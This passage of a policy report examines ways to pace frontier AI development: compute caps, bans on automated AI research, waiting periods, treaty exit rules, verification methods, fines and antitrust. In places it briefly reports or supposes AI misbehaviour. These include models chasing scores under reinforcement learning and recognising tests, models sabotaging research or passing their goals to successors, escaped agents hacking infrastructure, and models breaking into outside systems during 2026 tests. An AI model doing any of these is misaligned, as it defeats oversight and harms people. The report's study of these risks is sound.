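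Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, by contrast, its more heavily pretrained models have shown less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The stronger models are also better at recognising tests, which weakens this evidence. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

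Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers could easily manipulate the measure. A company near the limit would want its model to look less capable than it was, and might only have to make it predict one collection of text slightly worse. Companies also use different test data, so their figures are hard to compare. Outsiders cannot run OpenAI's test because the code is private.

Kaplan favours combining several measures instead of setting a single limit: scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside companies, and a wait before a frontier model helps develop its successor. The combination would be harder to evade, but somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results. OpenAI's proposal leaves even more undecided. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar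 la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role and does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that passed it.

### Banning only automated AI research

Another way to preserve most AI development is to forbid only the part that could make it uncontrollable. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the most worrying capability is automating AI research, because it could turn a manageable system into superintelligence before society had time to respond. Under its proposal, only an international project could train models that both exceeded a high compute threshold and were meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

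Companies could still build large models for other purposes. Governments might require a permit for each large training run, or they might ban the dangerous kind without requiring permits for the rest. Forethought considers permits more restrictive and the simple ban riskier. It expects either rule to be enforceable because only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so inspectors could test the models repeatedly during training. Governments would also subsidise AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating treaties. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use these products.

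The main difficulty is separating permitted capabilities from forbidden ones. AI research consists largely of programming, so a model good enough to sell as a programmer may also be good enough to help build its successor. Forethought concedes that buyers might also retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. It expects companies to make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research, but they would have to give up or weaken some of their most useful products.

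Casar's call in November for a ban on recursive self-improvement is narrower than the Sanders bill, and such a ban could avoid this problem if it covered an activity instead of a capability. A company could then sell a capable programming model as long as it did not use the model to develop a successor. How much this would slow development depends on the wording. A ban on any AI help with AI research would prohibit the way leading companies now work, while a ban on AI research with no human involvement would prohibit something that, according to Amodei, models cannot yet do.

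A ban only on full automation would still let research speed up enormously. If AI did 90% of the work almost instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would go ten times as fast. People could still stop the research, but only if they understood what they were approving. Pachocki also thinks the focus on full automation misses a nearer danger. As early as 2027, while people still run the research, AI could contribute a burst of discoveries about pretraining, as it recently did in mathematics.

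### Four options for American companies

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, then published *How to pace the US frontier*, which tentatively proposes four options, ordered from easiest to hardest to introduce.

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
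2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies would devote perhaps 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
3. **Older models for AI research.** Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist it.
4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

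The AI Futures Project would use either the second or the third option, not both, and would ideally move on to the fourth. To stop companies from passing off other work as safety research, it would make them publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for work that its rivals could use.

The nine-month rule resembles Amodei's waiting period but lasts at least three times as long. It would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably also get to use new models before those models took part in AI research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, since the rule would have little effect if they are right. Forethought's plan would prevent companies from building such models at all, whereas this rule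 would eventually let them use every model they build.

Fixed shares of computing power would cause most of their delay while models were still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project thinks delay is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with safety research. A limit on risk could slow development more as the danger grew, and it would reward a company for choosing a safer design as well as for going slowly. But it would depend on assessors who can quantify the danger and resist pressure from the companies. It would also be easier for a government to abuse than a limit on computing power that applied equally to everyone.

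Limiting monthly risk is not enough, because the risk accumulates over time. At the example limit, an average risk of about 1% per company per month, three companies would have a combined 42% chance of catastrophe over 18 months and 60% over 30 months. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls enough to more than offset the extra time.

The United States could apply all four options to its own companies for a short time without an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar view by another method. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about seven months, largely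 because Chinese labs learn from American models, and they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. These estimates make a short slowdown by one country look reasonable, but a longer one would need China's agreement.

### When to relax the limits

An agreement that slows AI also needs a way to decide when developers may go faster. Lennart Finke examines this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assuming that NATO members and China have agreed to cap training compute while a few weaker states remain outside. He reviewed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for declaring its purpose achieved and ending the whole treaty. Most explain only how a dissatisfied member can leave.

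Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

- **accuracy**, or whether the condition shows that the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper
- **preservation of sovereignty**, or whether a state can still act on its own changing view of the risks
- **verifiability**, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met
- **precedent**, or whether similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

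No condition does well on all of them. His ratings are qualitative, and these are the most relevant:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

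Lifting the cap on a fixed date is simple, but developers could spend the time before it preparing to race. A period without incidents might only show that the permitted models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. Pachocki's proposed monitoring milestone is one such condition, but developers would still have to define what counts as reaching it.

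Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to work out the conditions during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would then vote on them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This gives less protection than the MIRI draft's open-ended halt, but it may be easier to sign for the same reason.

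If efficiency tripled every year, a fixed compute cap would allow 243 times as much effective compute after five years, and if efficiency rose tenfold every year, 100,000 times as much. Unless the members regularly lowered the cap, much of the progress they meant to postpone could happen before they voted on whether to allow it.

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free of the cap by the time the centre was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, though the Biological Weapons Convention requires only three. Finke notes that faster construction would leave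 members still bound by the cap when the centre was ready, while reliable monitoring of chips could give them earlier warning. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

A short notice period helps the member that leaves, but gives the others little time to respond if it is leaving to get ahead. The danger grows as the agreement goes on, because members may build up computing power that the cap prevents them from using for training. The AI Futures Project compares this unused capacity to dry tinder, since it could feed a very fast race once the agreement ended. Under the MIRI draft's stricter exit terms, a departing state would lose its large chip clusters. That would remove most of the advantage of leaving, but a state that feared a rival outside the agreement would be much less willing to accept those terms.

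## How can compliance be checked and breaches punished?

A party that wants to go faster than an agreement allows can leave openly or stay in and cheat. The chance of catching a cheat depends partly on what inspectors have to observe, which varies with the kind of limit.

| Limit | What inspectors have to observe | What a cheat would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large chip clusters, or a cap on chip ownership | Where the chips are | A secret data centre |
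| Cap on training compute | Where the chips are and what they are doing | A training run disguised as service to customers |
| Evaluation commitment | Test records, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | A failed test, or a stronger model |
| Use limit | Requests and answers, or the customer's own conduct | One forbidden use among millions of permitted ones |
| Access limit | Lists of users, and every copy of the weights | An extra copy |
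| Waiting period | When training ended, and which models the researchers use | Early use of the new model |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

- declared models and their answers really came from the declared work
- those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreement's terms
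- known data centres do no undeclared work
- nobody has a large hidden data centre.

To enforce a cap on chip ownership, inspectors only have to find hidden data centres, because the cap applies whatever the chips are doing. Partial limits usually allow large clusters but restrict their use, so inspectors also have to check what the chips are running. A data centre training a forbidden model may have the same chips and use about the same amount of power as one training a permitted model.

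A full restriction is easier to check than a partial one only if it leaves little similar activity legal. Because the MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Some of the research it bans might not need a large cluster, and Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find it. A ban on all large clusters would be far easier to check, but it would also end most AI services people use.

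Some partial limits are easier to check than any ban. If a company has promised to run a particular test, it can hand over the records, and an inspector has to confirm only that the results came from the right model, without searching the world for hidden data centres. But if the company has promised to test every model it builds, the inspector also needs to know that it hasn't built any it didn't disclose.

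Use limits are the hardest to check from outside. A model can answer a question about pathogens in seconds on a few chips, whereas most of the methods Baker and colleagues describe can detect only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Even the victims of misuse may not notice it. OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, and some of the targeted organisations never noticed, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

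### Methods and their readiness

Counting chips is the most practical place to start. Advanced AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, whereas algorithms and data take up hardly any space. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the few factories that make them, and find existing ones through mandatory reports, electricity records, intelligence and short-notice inspections. They would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

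That threshold might be too low to enforce. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so 48 or 49 cards would reach MIRI's limit. Inspectors would have to track equipment that anyone can buy in a shop. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on clusters of thousands of AI chips. Larger inventories could also have gaps. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions that alleged smuggling of top-end chips came under scrutiny in November 2026.

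Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use several methods to find out what the chips are doing.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Which chips are present, and whether anyone has tampered with equipment | They may see secrets | Usable now, with long nuclear precedent |
| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip ran | The maker or owner may have tampered with the chip | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
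| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether total activity matches the declared work | Small breaches fall within the margin of error | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost any breach that employees know about | Employees may be loyal or afraid | Close to ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully | Close to ready |
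| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites, orders and plans | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | In use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until research had advanced substantially. No AI agreement between states relies on these methods yet. METR's team at Anthropic is the closest example of on-site inspection, but Anthropic invited it.

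A classifier can learn to infer from sensor readings of power draw, memory use and network traffic whether chips are training a model or serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such classifiers have succeeded in studies, but that nobody in those studies was trying to fool them. It suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code at some sites, so that they can train a classifier on reliably labelled examples and use it at other sites.

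Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. This requires the same inputs to give the same outputs every time, but they don't always. For instance, chips round decimal numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Calculating with whole numbers avoids this. The owner also has to store users' requests. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would cost 0.01% as much as processing the requests, but it could conflict with promises of privacy.

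Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and many people are likely to know about a large breach. A secret data centre, for example, involves builders, chip suppliers, operators, researchers and officials. Suppose each of 200 people who know about a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 people, it is only 18%. A government could make a report much less likely by picking loyal staff and threatening their families. Companies also increasingly leave research to AI agents, so future breaches may have fewer human witnesses.

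Baker and colleagues suggest that every relevant employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. They also suggest that inspectors pay rewards only after independently confirming a report, which would discourage false accusations.

Much of the evidence from these methods would be ambiguous. A strange power reading might come from a secret training run or from a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues propose first asking the party for clarification, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, and in extreme cases demanding that the party switch off its clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would be very expensive for an innocent party, so members would need to agree in advance who could order one.

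### What nuclear inspectors learned

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement: agreements to prevent the spread of weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but few states are known to have attempted serious violations under those systems, and a successful violation might still be secret.

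Inspectors under the older nonproliferation rules concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the system. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if inspectors examined only the models and data centres that companies chose to declare.

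Baker also finds that all the strongest systems replaced weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker recommends building a limited system for AI early, with powers that governments can extend quickly if they become more worried. Many obstacles would then be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. States have disclosed the locations of nuclear power plants and even weapons bases, so they might agree to disclose data centres too. But Baker expects governments to tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI as long as they consider it a lower priority.

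Secrecy could still prevent an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without weakening the inspected state. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states keep arming even when each would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

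That argument probably applies more strongly to AI. Unlike someone counting missiles, an inspector who sees a model's weights or training code could steal something of great value. The American lead is small enough that one leaked method might matter. Counting chips reveals much less than examining what they are doing, so rivals may be least willing to let each other check the partial limits that require close examination.

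Inspectors might reduce this conflict by running their tests inside sealed computers that report only whether the party has complied. A yes-or-no answer would reveal almost nothing else, whereas a report of even a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. But both sides would have to trust the sealed computers, and Baker and colleagues regard securing such equipment against a hostile government as an unsolved problem.

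### When does cheating pay?

A cheat that keeps its gain *G* whether or not anyone catches it will expect to lose money only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a company of that size could release a model 60 days early by skipping a promised test, and the model would add 5% to its revenue. The gain would be 17 × (60/92) × 0.05, or about $0.55 billion. At even odds of detection, the penalty would have to be more than $1.1 billion.

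Maximum fines under current laws differ greatly. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million that legislators originally approved. The EU's AI Act sets its maximum as a share of a company's worldwide turnover. The last column of the table is based on the maximum fine and an assumed yearly revenue of $68 billion, which is four quarters at $17 billion.

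| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1.02 billion |
| EU AI Act, forbidden uses | 7% of turnover, or €35 million if that is higher | $2.38 billion |

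The gain from cheating is about 1,100 times the expected fine for one violation of California's SB 53. A fine of 3% of turnover would deter the company if the chance of detection was above 27%. If the company counted profit instead of revenue, the gain at a gross margin of 40% would be $0.22 billion, still more than 400 times the expected fine under SB 53.

But the European fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which helps a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's projected revenue for 2025 was $4.5 billion, and a fine of 3% of that, or $135 million, would not cancel out the $0.55 billion gain even if detection were certain. Regulators could make up some of the difference by also forcing a company to withdraw the model or give up what it earned. If a company that was caught lost its whole gain, the fine needed with a 50% chance of detection would fall from $1.1 billion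 to $0.55 billion.

Detection also depends on the weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of catching a forbidden training run in a known data centre but only 20% in a hidden one. A cheat that can build a hidden one will do so, and the expected European fine falls to $0.41 billion, which is less than the gain. Adding inspectors at the known site would not make the hidden one easier to find. A second, independent method with a 20% chance of finding the hidden site would raise the total chance of detection to 36% and the expected fine to $0.73 billion.

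### Enforcement without a court

No court can fine China or the United States for breaking an AI agreement, but the other members can respond in kind. For example, if one side ends a waiting period early, the other can do the same. A partial limit suits this approach because the response can match the breach without ending the agreement. However, retaliation brings back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce, and it comes too late if the cheat has already gained a decisive lead.

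Members can also withhold something valuable from a violator. The MIRI draft would let them use sanctions, visa bans and export controls and, if those failed, disrupt the violator's work on superintelligence. A threat to withhold chips works only on a country that would otherwise receive them. The United States already restricts sales to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips as a test of relations after the November summit. A country that expects to lose its supply anyway has less reason to comply, so offering to restore access might work better than threatening to cut it off.

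A government has more power over its own companies. In June 2026, American export controls took two Anthropic models off the market within hours, without a trial. Governments can also punish companies by cancelling contracts, but the Pentagon did this to Anthropic for keeping its limits.

People harmed by a model may be able to sue its developer. This gives developers a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applies. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the damage could exceed the company's value. Damage to reputation is an even weaker penalty. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion nine months later. However, Anthropic had changed its promise openly, and a company caught secretly breaking one might suffer more.

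Chips or server enclosures that block unapproved work could eventually make some breaches impossible. Baker and colleagues warn that such controls could also be abused, since whoever held the only key could shut down a rival's data centres. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the controls.

### Antitrust law and pacts among companies

Companies may face heavier penalties for agreeing to slow down together than for breaking such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat an agreement on the pace of AI development as one to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Agreements to share information about dangers are much safer legally, because each company still decides for itself what to build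 and when to release it.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and that the law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want the court to stop the alleged agreement and award triple damages. If ten million subscribers who paid $20 a month had each lost 5% of a year's value, triple damages would be $360 million.

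Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said the day after Altman's reply that OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

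This evidence seems thin. Several executives can favour slower progress without agreeing to slow down together, and Lehane's talks appear to have concerned cooperation on safety, not a pact on pace, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are false. But good motives may not make a real pact lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The AI case is still at an early stage. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants.

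Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Officials were sceptical. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward offered to meet any lab with a concern, and two former enforcers also thought existing law was adequate.

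Antitrust law may leave room for most safety work. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk, and a similar statement could cover warnings about dangerous models. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, but that description includes no protection for companies that agree to a delay.

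Antitrust law also complicates enforcement. To check on one another, companies would have to exchange details of training runs and release dates, the kind of information that competitors should not share. If they jointly refused to supply chips to a company that broke the agreement, that company could accuse them of an illegal boycott. An independent evaluator that told the others only whether each company had complied would reduce the information-sharing problem. A law requiring the delay would deal with both problems, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another.

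### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 would let each country warn the other but not inspect it. They also created a regular dialogue on AI, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November. They also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

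The channel could prevent an accident from looking like an attack. If an escaped American agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Beijing might assume that Washington had sent it. A quick warning could help if Beijing believed it. But either government could also falsely call a deliberate attack an accident.

The United States and China have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers when the other side calls. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce more warnings but also reveal more about each country's models and weaknesses.

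Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. American rules are not yet adequate for this. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and New York will give them 72 hours, by which time an escaped agent could have caused a crisis. Both laws send the reports to state officials. A federal rule would need to require reports within hours and send them directly to the people who run the channel.

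An incident channel with technical staff at both ends might later help with verifying an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that arms control treaties have benefited from permanent commissions where experts from each side discuss ambiguous findings before either side makes an accusation. The channel could serve a similar purpose. No such agreement exists yet, and Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

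## How can one tell whether a partial agreement lowers risk?

Even perfect inspections would show only whether the parties had kept an agreement, not whether it had changed their behavior or whether the danger had fallen.

Suppose ten companies would each spend 10% of their computing power on safety research without any agreement. If they promise 10% and all keep the promise, they comply fully but do no more safety research than they would have done anyway. If they promise 30% but each spends only 20%, they all break the agreement, yet they double the computing power spent on safety research. Even then the risk might not fall, because the extra research could fail, or the companies could treat it as a reason to build stronger models sooner.

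### What high compliance shows

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law and politics found that states mostly keep their treaties, even though other states rarely punish breaches. Some concluded that punishment matters little. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, leading members of this "managerial" school, blamed most breaches on unclear wording, a lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state was doing.

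*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states usually comply with treaties but disputes that this is good evidence of cooperation. It compares using compliance rates to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may play as accurately as before because it has switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom negotiate one they expect to break. A compliance rate therefore means little unless one knows how far the treaty made states depart from what they would have done without it.

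A model of two trading countries shows why a more demanding treaty needs more enforcement. Without an agreement, each country charges a tariff of 100%. Each would gain by cheating on a deal to cut tariffs, and the only penalty is that the other country stops cooperating for a while. A 5% cut holds if the penalty lasts for two periods. For deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the penalty has to last longer. Even if cheating would end cooperation permanently, the countries can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

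Arms control gives this argument some support. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number already built or under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Both countries could comply while largely following their existing plans. Later treaties such as START made deep cuts without providing for penalties, so they look like counterexamples. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, and that nobody knows how many weapons it would have kept without a treaty. This reply is fair, but it makes their argument hard to disprove.

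Both schools can cite the rules on oil pollution from ships as evidence. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and almost every owner complied despite the cost. The managerial school's explanation is that inspectors can spot a missing tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Since easier detection and heavier penalties arrived together, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. An AI agreement could copy both by requiring monitoring equipment in data centres and cutting off chip supplies to any centre without it.

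Other scholars stress that parties may keep a promise because they think they ought to. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, argue that appeals to such norms and to self-interest improve compliance more when governments combine them. Downs and colleagues partly agree. They think new ideas, technology and prices have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement together, but that negotiators know much less about changing a country's ideas than about setting a penalty.

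### Scoring companies on their promises

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the model weights and label AI-generated audio and images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence of each in documents the companies released by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

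These scores measure what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets no credit, though it may have good security reasons for not disclosing this. The average score for protecting weights was low, but the paper gives it as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table.

Some of the high scores required little effort. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The commitment on labelling sound and images had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically received full marks. The other half averaged 84%.

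The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case much of the gap existed before anyone signed. They suggest that companies report, perhaps after six months, on what they have done to meet each commitment and whether it changed their conduct. Companies would have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but outsiders could at least question specific claims.

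The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to assess in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. At the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the promise. Four more companies had joined by late 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

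*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provisions any company had adopted would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause.

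On this test, a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one that writes little down. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

Evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks comes mostly from individual cases. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until three weeks later, and the report was only six pages long. British lawmakers called this a failure to honour the Seoul commitments, according to Fortune (2025). Google had told Fortune that it tested the model before release. If it did, the delay kept outsiders uninformed but may not have made the model more dangerous.

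xAI's case is more worrying. Its draft framework set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Anyone who checked Grok 4 only against the final text would have found no threshold crossed. Anyone assessing a voluntary promise therefore has to check how its text has changed as well as what the company has done.

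The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts considered much more than promises, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026, including the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, which concerns plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe, was a D+.

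Each grade averages the opinions of experts who each decided how much weight to give the indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. They are also a poor guide to how much danger each company poses. Mistral came last, but a careless company with weak models may be less dangerous than a careful one with very strong models. The grades don't show what caused a company's behaviour either. For example, the Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

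The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. The pledges were easy to keep while those limits were far away. This finding bears directly on whether promises work.

### When effort moves elsewhere

An agreement can change behaviour as intended and still do little good if the parties shift their effort to something it does not limit, which is called displacement. A well-known example comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains.

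Navies then raced to build cruisers, many of them close to the maximum size and armed with the largest permitted guns. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of these ships, the limit became a minimum as well as a maximum. The governments negotiated again in 1927 and 1930 to close the gap.

The treaty did not cause all of this competition in cruisers. Several navies were already building fast cruisers before the conference, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), and a British class had already encouraged the move to larger guns. The treaty probably still held back the naval race as a whole, because a 10,000-ton cruiser was much less powerful than a battleship and less than a third of the size the treaty allowed for one.

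Stricter inspections would not have prevented the shift. Inspectors could have caught the Japanese cruiser *Atago*, which was 20% heavier than Japan had announced, but they would not have objected to a large fleet of cruisers that obeyed the limit.

Leakage is the share of an agreement's risk reduction that displacement cancels out. If an agreement removes ten units of risk and four reappear elsewhere, leakage is 40%.

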